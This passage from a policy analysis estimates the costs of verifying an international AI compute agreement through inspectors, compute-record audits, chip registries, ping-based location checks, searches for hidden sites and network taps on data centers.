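The assumed cost per employee, however, is higher than the IAEA's. Its safeguards department spent about $224,000 per employee at the accounting rate, including equipment. The CTBTO spent about $486,000 per fixed-term employee in 2025, but much of that went to its sensor network. With the IAEA's figures for both field days and cost per employee, the quarterly visits would cost $207 million, only 8 percent more than the original estimate. At $1.15 to the euro, they would cost $238 million.

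| Regime for 200 sites | Inspectors | All employees | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly visits, 100 field days | 160 | 480 | $192 million |
| Quarterly visits, 52 field days | 308 | 923 | $369 million |
| Quarterly visits, 52 field days, $224,000 per employee | 308 | 923 | $207 million |
| Resident inspectors, 320 support staff | 2,000 | 2,320 | $928 million |
| Resident inspectors, support factor of three | 2,000 | 6,000 | $2.4 billion |

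The support factor of three matches the IAEA's safeguards department, but it is less certain for resident inspectors. Support work depends on how many images and records the agency has to review, which need not grow with the number of people on shift. If the 320 support staff from the quarterly regime could also support the residents, the cost would fall to $928 million.

The United States kept thirty inspectors at a single factory in Votkinsk, which suggests that the higher figure may be more realistic. At thirty per site, the 200 sites would need 6,000 inspectors, not counting support staff at headquarters. That is as many people as the whole agency employs in the most expensive row.

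All of these costs rise with the number of sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that training spread over many places will become efficient enough that verifiers will have to cover small data centers too. Under the original assumptions, quarterly visits to 500 sites would cost $480 million. Scher and Thiergart mention 1 megawatt as a possible threshold for registration, which would cover thousands or even tens of thousands of data centers.

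Small sites take less time to inspect, so visiting them costs less. Sending two inspectors to each of 5,000 small sites for four one-day visits a year would cost the same $480 million. Resident inspectors would not be cheaper at small sites, because even a small building needs someone on every shift. Stationing them at all 5,000 sites would require 50,000 inspectors and, with full support, cost $60 billion a year. Resident inspectors are therefore practical only if states first move their chips into a few hundred places.

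### Cameras, seals and surprise visits

Resident inspectors cost about $11 million more per site each year than quarterly visits, so replacing them with cameras and seals could save at most that much, before equipment costs. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing cameras at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. They also propose monitoring the doors through which equipment enters and leaves, a method used at missile factories under START I.

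Remote monitoring equipment could shorten visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system in which inspectors visit only the largest clusters and might only check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Such limited checks would also reveal fewer trade secrets.

Seals would save less at a data center than at a nuclear store. If each rack holds 72 chips, the reference case has about 280,000 racks. Sealing each one would take more than ten times as many seals as the IAEA verified in 2023. Technicians also have to open the racks for repairs. If they opened each rack just twice a year, they would break nearly eight seals a day at every site, and an inspector or a camera would have to watch each repair. Seals are better suited to switched-off racks, cable ducts and the monitoring equipment.

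Short-notice inspections make it harder for an operator to prepare. Wasil and colleagues take the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state can request a "challenge inspection" if it suspects a violation. Short notice is most useful for detecting physical changes, since an operator who has moved 1,000 chips to another building may not be able to bring them back in a day.

Inspection is much less useful against a forbidden training run. If the four five-day visits came at random times, the chance that at least one would overlap with a twelve-day run would be about 16 percent. For a three-hour run that uses the whole site, it would be about 5 percent. Even if a visit overlapped, the inspectors would have to recognize what the chips were doing.

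Surprise visits can replace some scheduled ones, so they don't have to add many days in the field. The extra cost comes from keeping people ready to travel. Keeping four teams of four on call every day would require about 27 more inspectors and cost $32 million a year, including support staff. Operators would also bear costs if visits delayed their work.

### Auditing the compute records

Since inspectors can't see what the chips are computing, auditors could check the operator's own records, as accountants do. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of AI development, proposed such a system for AI companies (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Companies would regularly report how they use their computing power, and third-party auditors, ideally with government support, would verify the reports.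 The auditors would have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the claimed uses and that the company isn't hiding more elsewhere.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records. For every job, the company logs the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research jobs, it adds the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer jobs, it adds the model and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). It also keeps the transcript, unless it has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

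The company then converts all this into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases in this category are unclear. Their example company uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks with an estimate of the error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not advance capabilities. To make false reporting risky, they would include the reports first in the safety framework that companies publish under a California law, SB 53, and later in financial disclosures, where misreporting has legal consequences.

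Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies try hard to evade the rules. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how much computing power the rules allow for training a model. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If the chips are H100s, training a model with 10^24 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-hours, so 6 percent of the site's total would be enough to train about 180 such models. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, it would still be enough to train almost two models of that size.

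The disclosures are better suited to a cap on the share of computing that a company may use to develop more capable AI. In announcing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI research systems) by a year. If the error is 6 percentage points, a company that reports 15 percent might be using 21 percent, which would break the rule but is still far below 64 percent.

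The best available guide to the price of such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). They define four levels of audit and give rough cost estimates, which they call very uncertain. An audit of a single AI system lasting a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A longer audit that also examines the company's practices might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels give auditors continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year.

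An international agreement would require audits that can withstand a determined attempt to deceive the auditors, and only the highest level is meant to do that. Audits at that level would involve several independent teams, unannounced inspections and destructive testing of some hardware samples for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think such audits are infeasible today and might become possible in late 2027 at the earliest, if large investments begin soon.

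Several million dollars a year seems plausible for checking the records of one cooperative company. Thirty projects every two weeks is 780 a year. If each takes an auditor two days to check, the work requires seven full-time auditors, who would cost $2.8 million at $400,000 each. But the estimate looks too low for an audit that can withstand deception by a government. At the same rate, $5 million pays for about twelve people, who could hardly form several independent teams and also make surprise visits to many data centers.

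Audits would add to the cost of inspections without replacing them, because auditors need a reliable count of the chips to know how many chip-hours the records should add up to. If 20 operators owned the 200 sites and each audit cost $5 million, the audits would cost $100 million a year and bring the total with quarterly visits to about $290 million. Even this spending might not be enough to verify a limit. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not reliably verify rules on data-center computing today, but expect that states could do so after about five years of serious effort, including new monitoring hardware.

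### Finding and paying the inspectors

The agency that makes quarterly visits would have 480 employees, a little over half as many as the IAEA's safeguards department. Finding 2,000 resident inspectors would be much harder if they all had to be AI experts. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing, so the agency could need most of them.

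Most inspectors would not need such rare skills, since trained technicians can read identifiers, check seals and compare cabling with a plan. Experts matter more for judging whether a training record is plausible or an unusual setup has an innocent explanation. If each team of four included one AI expert, the quarterly visits would require only 40 AI experts.

Those 40 experts would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues say that a body overseeing such a lucrative industry has to pay more than the government does. They point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that supervises the auditors of American public companies and can pay higher salaries. The pay an inspector would give up by leaving industry depends on the job and the value of company shares, so any single figure is a guess. If each of the 40 experts cost $1 million a year instead of $400,000, quarterly visits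 would cost $24 million more a year. The increase would be $96 million if all 160 inspectors were paid at that rate, and $1.2 billion for 2,000 resident inspectors.

Rules on independence would add to the cost. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move from AI companies to auditing or back. If the agency paid inspectors for one year of waiting after every four years of work, its spending on inspectors' pay would rise by a quarter. Brundage and colleagues also suggest enlarging the pool of auditors by training academic researchers, including graduate students, and by accrediting people at several grades so that the less qualified can do limited tasks. New recruits would need time to learn the job, but the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues gives states only 120 days to move their chips into declared sites.

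A state may refuse to admit some of the inspectors an AI agency has hired and trained. Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, and in June 2024 the IAEA's governing board called on it to reverse the decision, according to the IAEA (2025). An AI agency with only 40 experts could be badly weakened if a major state rejected ten of them, so it would have to employ more than the formula gives.

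## Chip registries, location checks and the search for undeclared sites

An inspector who reads identifiers at a data center can tell that chips are missing only if there is already a complete list of what should be there. A chip registry is a list of every covered chip's identity, owner and location. Adding a chip to it costs very little at the factory, more after the chip has changed hands a few times, and much more if the owner is hiding it.

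### From the factory to the shredder

The first step is to record each chip's identity. The manufacturer gives the chip a serial number and, ideally, a secret cryptographic key, which the chip uses to prove its identity by signing messages. There are few places to do this. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* estimates that probably fewer than a dozen companies sell chips powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Suppose there are 20 advanced chip plants, which is a generous count, and the verifier stations four inspectors at each to compare output with the manufacturer's reports. Suppose it also employs 20 people to run the database. At $400,000 each, those 100 employees would cost $40 million a year.

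After that, owners have to report every sale and transfer. A 2023 report on chip smuggling by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sets out how this could work for American exports. Anyone who exported or passed on a covered chip would report its serial number, model, end user and destination building to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls. IAPS expects the reporting to take about one full-time employee per exporting company, because large vendors already track their products in software. It conservatively estimates that BIS would spend $10 million to $12 million a year on the registry and a program of random checks.

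The estimate of one employee per company looks reasonable for a chip designer but is less informative about the many smaller firms further down the supply chain. If 500 distributors, server makers and data center operators each needed one employee at $240,000 a year, together they would spend $120 million a year, three times as much as the verifier in the example above.

Physical counts test whether the reports are true. IAPS calculated that BIS would have to sample 500 chips out of 1 million, or 4,600 out of 10 million, to know with 90 percent confidence that nobody had smuggled 10,000 or more. By the formula that gave 300 chips for a single site, samples of about 230 and 2,300 would be enough, and the IAPS samples would give about 99 percent confidence. In both calculations, the required sample depends on the share of chips missing, so the same 10,000 chips become harder to notice as the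 total grows.

The last step is proof of destruction. Without it, an owner could report working chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site. If chips last five years, owners in the reference case would retire 4 million a year. Ten shredding plants, each with four witnesses and scanners to read the identifiers, would cost $16 million a year in staff, or $4 per scrapped chip. Letting every operator destroy its own chips would be more convenient but would need witnesses at 200 sites.

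Chips that left the factory before the registry existed are much harder to list. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, the export-control researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and could be diverted at each transaction. Some of the trade is open. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS (2025) calculated that the sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though it considers the data patchy and probably unreliable.

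Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is 4.4 percent of the world total of about 15 million at the time, with a range of 2 to 11 percent. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. In 2023, IAPS estimated that if China-linked buyers attempted large-scale smuggling, they had only about a one-in-five chance of smuggling more than 25,000 chips in 2025. Experts who studied the problem closely greatly underestimated it, which is a reason for caution about any estimate of how many chips a treaty would miss.

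The United States cannot account for these chips, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are. If China joined an agreement and wanted it to work, it could register them. The untracked chips would also matter less as the world total grew. If that total kept doubling every nine months and every new chip were registered, an untracked share of 4.4 percent would shrink to 0.3 percent in three years. However, the number of untracked chips would stay the same, and a treaty that limited chip production would slow the fall in their share.

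### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification could replace many of the physical counts. GPS is the obvious method, but its signals often don't reach the inside of a data center, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. The better method measures the delay of a signal. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. As nothing travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

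maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time means the chip can be at most 150 kilometers farther away. If a server in Tokyo gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers of Tokyo and can't be in China. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

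The method is imprecise in practice because signals in optical cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, take indirect routes and wait in queues. The maximum distance calculated from the speed of light is therefore usually much larger than the true distance. A verifier can lower this limit by assuming typical network speeds, but then an owner with a private cable could make a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS expects a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, which is often enough to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country, as export controls require.

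A treaty needs more than that, because a chip moved from a declared site to a hidden hall across town would still pass the check. The verifier could put a landmark server inside each declared site, but would then need to know the chip's own response time precisely, since every microsecond of uncertainty in that time adds 150 meters of uncertainty to the chip's distance from the server. A chip that is switched off can't reply, so inspectors would have to count and seal the chips that operators must shut down under the treaty.

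The signature is another weak point, because an owner who extracts a chip's secret key can have a small device near the landmark server answer in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each chip instead by tiny physical differences in its hardware, which would be harder to copy. The prototype recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

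IAPS estimates that a software version would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the same figure for the necessary firmware update, but it comes from the same research and is not a second estimate. For the reference case's 20 million chips, $1 million is 5 cents per chip. That can hardly cover secure servers at hundreds of sites or staff to investigate chips that fail to respond. If just 1 percent failed to respond in a given month, staff would have to account for 200,000 chips, most of which would probably be broken or in transit.

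The chip industry disagrees about whether the method is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking rules in a proposed US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had said privately, though not in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

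### Pings compared with inspections

The most thorough comparison of costs is in *Tracking AI Chips*, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published in September 2026. In it, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged five kinds of method by whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation, which checks a chip's location by signal delay, met all four criteria.

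They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Pings also scale better, because a server can time one more chip for almost nothing, while an inspector has to visit it. The ranking is convincing within the range of assumptions they tested, but it doesn't establish that pings find enough chips to make a treaty safe.

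CSET expects a ping system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", to produce leads for investigators and to make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends pinging all chips and following up leads with physical inspections. BIS would first let companies choose their own method, and could impose one after a test period. A single organization would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and a certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. An international version would need a third party that both the United States and China trust, and finding one could be harder than funding the system.

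IAPS reaches similar conclusions about methods that could be ready in about a year. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) describes on-site inspections as effective but costly and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspections need fewer resources, but an owner could stage them or generate the footage with AI. Delay-based checks are relatively cheap but reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored in a warehouse. Avellar also recommends automated checks of who owns a customer before a sale. These can catch a front company but can't monitor the chips afterward.

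*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, an IAPS paper by Grunewald, estimates the cost of inspections by private auditors, whom importers would hire and BIS would accredit. It calculates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $2.50 per chip, which is 0.005 percent of the purchase price. Grunewald treats this as an upper bound because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods.

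Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so each would cost about $3,000. The IAEA spends about twenty times as much per verification visit, including the cost of its laboratories and headquarters. A commercial auditor could plausibly count servers and inspect a few of them in a day for $3,000, but an international team that has to detect deception by a government would cost much more. At the IAEA's average cost per visit, the same schedule would cost about $51 per chip, or 0.1 percent of the chip's price.

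Multiplying Grunewald's figures by 20 gives $50 million a year and 16,800 inspections for the reference case. That would be 84 visits to each site, far more than necessary, because the number of visits needed depends mainly on the number of sites. If visits are random, a site needs an average of three every six months to have a 95 percent chance of at least one in that period. The 200 sites would therefore need 1,200 visits a year, compared with 800 under the quarterly schedule.

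### What the United States would spend

The Chip Security Act, which Foster supports, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a security mechanism such as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031, for 10 additional employees at an average of $240,000 a year each.

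The $12 million covers only the agency's work on rules, licenses and reports, so it is a small part of the cost of tracking chips. The office leaves out what exporters would spend on the security mechanisms, because federal law does not count the conditions of an export license as a mandate on private companies. It does count the cost to companies that don't need a license but would have to answer requests for information, and expects that cost to stay below a threshold of $214 million a year.

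The cost to exporters will depend on which mechanism the government chooses. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text passed by a House committee in March lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the audit date could borrow chips to fill empty racks. Congress may put the bill into the annual defense act. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip export bills, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

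BIS's budget is growing quickly from a small base. In April 2025, Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported that a $20 million freeze affected 10.5 percent of the budget, which implies a total of about $190 million. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar thinks would still not close the gap in resources. The Senate's spending bill would provide $414.2 million, more than twice the 2025 level, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

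This money pays for controls on many kinds of goods. Grunewald says that BIS conducts about 1,500 checks on foreign buyers a year, and that one officer is responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. He thinks a team of 6 to 14 employees could oversee the private auditors. At $240,000 per employee, the team would cost $1.4 million to $3.4 million a year.

A treaty could use much of what BIS builds, and Avellar suggests using export controls as a test for future agreements. But because BIS tracks exports, its registry would not include chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest data centers are, or chips that Chinese companies make for domestic use.

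### A cost per chip

The steps in a chip's life can be combined into one formula:

annual cost = chips × (registry + location checks + share counted × cost per count + share scrapped × cost per scrapped chip)

Location checks using 200 landmark servers, at $50,000 a year each, and 25 employees would cost $20 million a year. This is far more than IAPS's estimate, and it allows for secure installation and for following up on chips that don't respond.

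If physically counting each chip takes ten minutes of working time, a visiting inspector would cost about $250 per chip and a permanent crew at the site about $38. The inspector's figure is higher because the $12,000 for each day in the field also pays for travel, support staff and days at headquarters. The crew's figure assumes 220 eight-hour shifts a year and excludes support staff. The table uses visiting inspectors for quarterly samples of 300 chips per site, and permanent crews for a full count once a year.

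| Item | Per chip per year | 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and factory inspectors | $2.00 | $40 million |
| Location checks | $1.00 | $20 million |
| Witnessed scrapping | $0.80 | $16 million |
| Sampled counts, 240,000 a year | $3.00 | $60 million |
| **Total with sampled counts** | **$6.80** | **$136 million** |
| Full count instead of samples | $37.90 | $758 million |
| **Total with a full count** | **$41.70** | **$834 million** |

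The $60 million for sampled counts is already part of the $192 million for quarterly inspections, so only the remaining $76 million is new. A full count would take about 1,900 people, nearly all the working time of the 2,000 resident inspectors in the more expensive staffing plan. Counting only the reference case's 280,000 racks, at the same ten minutes each, would cost about $11 million. However, a rack count would not detect an owner who removed the chips and left the rack in place.

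In the reference case, computing equipment costs $56,000 per chip, and even the full count adds less than 0.1 percent to that. The main argument against a full count is that it adds little to the quarterly samples, which already have a 95 percent chance of detecting when 1 percent of a site's chips are missing. A full count once a year would also leave months between counts in which an owner could move chips.

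### Looking for sites nobody has declared

A complete registry would make the search easier, because any registered chips moved to a hidden site would be missing from their recorded locations. The verifier would know how many were missing and who last owned them, but would still have to find them. It would also have to find any chips that never entered the registry, perhaps because they were made in a secret factory.

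Satellite images work best for finding large sites, where construction, power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. Fifty analysts at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, and 10,000 commercial images at an assumed $1,000 each would add $10 million. Buying more images would do little to help find a few racks in an ordinary office building.

Electricity use has the same limitation. The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025 needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about 2 megawatts, as much as 1,700 households and less than many factories. The signal is also getting weaker because computing performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, according to the same paper. After about two and a half years, a site needs only half as much power for the same computing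 capacity. Utilities already meter their customers, so collecting the data costs little, but a government that is hiding a site could withhold the records or build its own power plant.

Customs records can reveal chips that cross borders. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A few analysts could cheaply repeat this comparison for every pair of countries. The gap suggests smuggling but does not show which buildings the chips went to.

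Kondi (*Covert Compute*, 2026) combined trade data with company records and Chinese government records to get closer to identifying the buyers. She found three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia, and traced the owners of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. Chips that a country makes and uses itself never appear in customs records, so this method would miss the most serious kind of hidden program.

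To find undeclared sites, the verifier would depend on whistleblowers and on national intelligence services, which would watch other countries' AI programs even without a treaty. It could also use records that customs offices and electricity companies already keep for other reasons. None of this spending would appear in a treaty budget, even though the treaty might depend on it. The additional cost would be for the analysts whom governments assign to AI, who might then have less time to study other threats. Feldgoise mentions that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already relies on intelligence, industry tips and voluntary disclosures as well as its own checks.

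An international agency can't rely only on governments for tips about undeclared sites. A government may withhold a tip that would reveal its source, or share only a conclusion that the other side dismisses as invented. The agency therefore needs some analysts of its own and the means to inspect suspected sites. Under the MIRI draft, it could make up to 40 challenge inspections a year in the United States and China together. If ten inspectors spent five days on each, at $12,000 per inspector per day, 40 inspections would cost $24 million. Adding the satellite analysts and images would bring the cost of the agency's search to $54 million a year.

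Whistleblower rewards would add to the cost only when they led to the discovery of a site. A $10 million reward for revealing a site with 100,000 chips would be less than 0.2 percent of the value of the site's computing equipment. Protecting the whistleblower, and possibly their family, from a hostile government could cost more than the reward and would be much harder to arrange.

### Why the last few percent cost most

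The cost of finding hidden chips rises as the sites get smaller, for two reasons. Each successful visit finds fewer chips, and more of the leads are wrong, because a small cluster looks like many other things. As a formula:

cost per chip found = cost per visit ÷ (share of leads that prove right × chips at the site)

Suppose two inspectors check each lead in one day, at a cost of $24,000 per lead, and 1 million chips are missing, or 5 percent of those in the reference case. The shares of correct leads below are also assumptions.

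| Chips at each site | Leads that prove right | Cost per chip found | Missing chips | Cost of finding them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 2 | $4.80 | 800,000 | $4 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5 | $120 | 150,000 | $18 million |
| 100 | 1 in 20 | $4,800 | 50,000 | $240 million |

The smallest sites hold only 0.25 percent of the 20 million chips, but finding them takes more than 90 percent of the money. The agency would also have to make 10,000 visits to small sites, most of them to innocent businesses, and many governments would object long before it finished. These figures cover only the visits, not the cost of getting the leads, which probably also rises as the sites get smaller.

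Whether the last few percent are worth finding depends on the compute limit. At the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a hidden site with 100 H100s could complete a forbidden run in about four months. At a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same site would need 33 years, and the verifier could ignore it if it worked alone. But if the owner linked 500 such sites without losing much efficiency, together they could reach 10^26 FLOP in 24 days.

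## Network taps and other equipment added to existing data centers

Registries and inspections can establish where the chips are but not what they compute, so the verifier also needs instruments that record continuously. Some researchers have therefore looked for equipment that a verifier could add to existing data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five call for tamper-proof cameras and four for measurements outside the chip, such as power readings and network taps. Of these, only network taps seem to have a detailed published cost estimate.

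### What a tap records

To protect the operator's secrets, a network tap sends the verifier only a timestamp and a hash of the traffic it copies. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one, but nobody can calculate the data from the hash.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, April 2026) describes how a verifier could use these hashes. The operator declares what the chips are doing and stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator must enter the matching data into a secure computing facility. If the data produce the same hash, the operator has not altered them. A re-computation check can then show whether the declared work explains the traffic.

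The operator also needs protection, because a tap could be built to leak secrets along with the hashes. A passive splitter, which diverts part of the light in an optical fiber, can give the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else.

The cost depends on which cables the verifier taps. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips answering customers' questions exchanges less than 1 gigabit per second with the outside world. The network linking that unit to others can carry about 205,000 gigabits per second. A tap can easily process all of the outside traffic, but only a tiny sample of the traffic among the chips.

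### Traffic with the outside world

An operator who runs forbidden work has to get instructions into the data center and results out of it. Taps on the few cables that leave the building could catch both, provided there is no other way in or out.

Cankaya's cost estimate starts from a 256-chip unit of the H100's generation. Based on figures published by DeepSeek, the unit would produce about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token travels in a wrapper of about 250 bytes:

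385,000 tokens × 250 bytes = 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, per second

A data center with 200,000 chips has about 780 such units and would send out 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic. The taps then need 150 FPGAs, which are chips that the buyer can configure after manufacture, to process 400 gigabits per second each. They also need 300 transceivers, which convert light into electrical signals and back:

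150 FPGAs × $5,000 + 300 transceivers × $450 = $885,000

The taps would add just under 0.01 percent to the cost of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with 200,000 chips built for about $9.3 billion. The technology is well proven. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic, and regulators rely on such records even when traders dispute them.

### The Secure Gateway Device

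A simple tap would miss messages that the operator hides in the traffic's form instead of its content. The sender can freely choose some of the addresses, sequence numbers and padding in data packets, and can also encode messages in the gaps between packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" designed to remove these hiding places.

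The device would sit between the point where outside encryption ends and the data center's internal network. It would overwrite the packets' free fields with random numbers, hold the packets briefly, and release them on a fixed schedule. It would also hash their contents. Each side would supply half of the randomness and commit to its half before seeing the other's, so neither could choose the result. The two sides would not need a processor they both trust, because each could watch what the other's components send.

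Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and its parts to cost less than the labor. Five engineers working for six months at $400,000 a year each would cost $1 million, which would pay for a prototype, perhaps connected to a single server. Certification, production and testing by skilled attackers would come later and could easily cost more.

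Storage could cost about 30 times as much as the taps themselves. If 100,000 chips run at full speed and the operator keeps every wrapped token for a year, the record takes up 1,260 petabytes. Cankaya and colleagues price the hard drives at about €22.5 million. For the 200 sites of the reference case, this comes to €4.5 billion, or $5.2 billion at $1.15 to the euro. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Most of the stored data is repetitive wrapping, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that better storage methods could shrink the volume by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold reduction would cut the cost to $52 million.

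The device still leaves one large gap, because an operator could hide a message in an AI model's choice of words. The model often has several plausible next words, and small rounding differences between chips make its exact choices hard to reproduce. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Software that gives exactly repeatable answers would largely close the gap, and some AI developers already use it.

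### Traffic among the chips

Taps inside the data center could detect a hidden training run in progress, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. This traffic is too large to record in full. At full speed, the links from one 256-chip unit would carry about 2,200 petabytes a day, more than all the outside traffic of 100,000 chips in a year.

Cankaya therefore proposes a passive splitter on every fiber and an optical switch that connects a randomly chosen fiber to a single FPGA. The operator can't predict which fiber the tap will record next. The tap would capture about 0.01 percent of the traffic, or 20 gigabits per second. The estimate for one unit has these parts:

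- 256 splitters, at a trivial cost
- one optical switch with 256 inputs, at $10,000 to $15,000
- one FPGA, at $5,000
- splices and other components, which bring the total to about $25,000

At the price of Colossus 1, a 256-chip unit costs about $12 million, so this tap adds 0.2 percent. The tap samples little of the traffic, but if a hidden run produced 1 percent of that traffic, 300 random samples would have a 95 percent chance of including some of it, by the same formula as for missing chips. Matching a sample to declared work is harder, because the operator would have to label the data with the job and the training step, and the verifier would have to rerun part of the job.

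The top of Cankaya's range, 1.5 percent, applies where the existing fibers are unsuitable. Many short links use cheaper fiber that leaves too little light for a tap to split. Replacing the transceivers in one layer of the network takes 512 transceivers per unit, which would cost about $150,000 at $585 a pair. Adding the $25,000 tap brings the total to 1.5 percent of the unit's price. An operator who orders suitable transceivers when building the data center would pay only about 0.1 percent extra. Since the industry is moving to suitable fiber anyway, retrofits should cost less over time.

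Taps on the separate network that connects the chips to storage could show which models and datasets the operator loads. One unit's storage network has 128 links of 200 gigabits per second, but its average load is about 6 percent of capacity, so Cankaya plans for enough processing to handle 12 percent, or 3,000 gigabits per second. This requires $15,000 to $30,000 of FPGAs and $20,000 to $30,000 of optical receivers, which together add 0.3 to 0.5 percent to the unit's cost. An appendix gives 0.6 to 0.75 percent instead, which roughly matches the total if the operator also has to replace transceivers at a cost of about $37,000.

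The table applies the percentages to a one-gigawatt campus at $41 billion and to the $1.64 trillion of assets in the reference case.

| Tapped traffic | Share of data center cost | One gigawatt | Reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the outside world | under 0.01% | under $4.1 million | under $164 million |
| With storage | 0.3–0.5% | $123–205 million | $4.9–8.2 billion |
| Among chips | 0.2–1.5% | $82–615 million | $3.3–24.6 billion |
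| All three | 0.5–2% | $205–824 million | $8.2–33 billion |

Cankaya aims to keep the cost of hardware and deployment under 5 percent of the cost of the monitored computing, and ideally under 1 percent. All three kinds of tap together would meet the 5 percent target but might exceed 1 percent.

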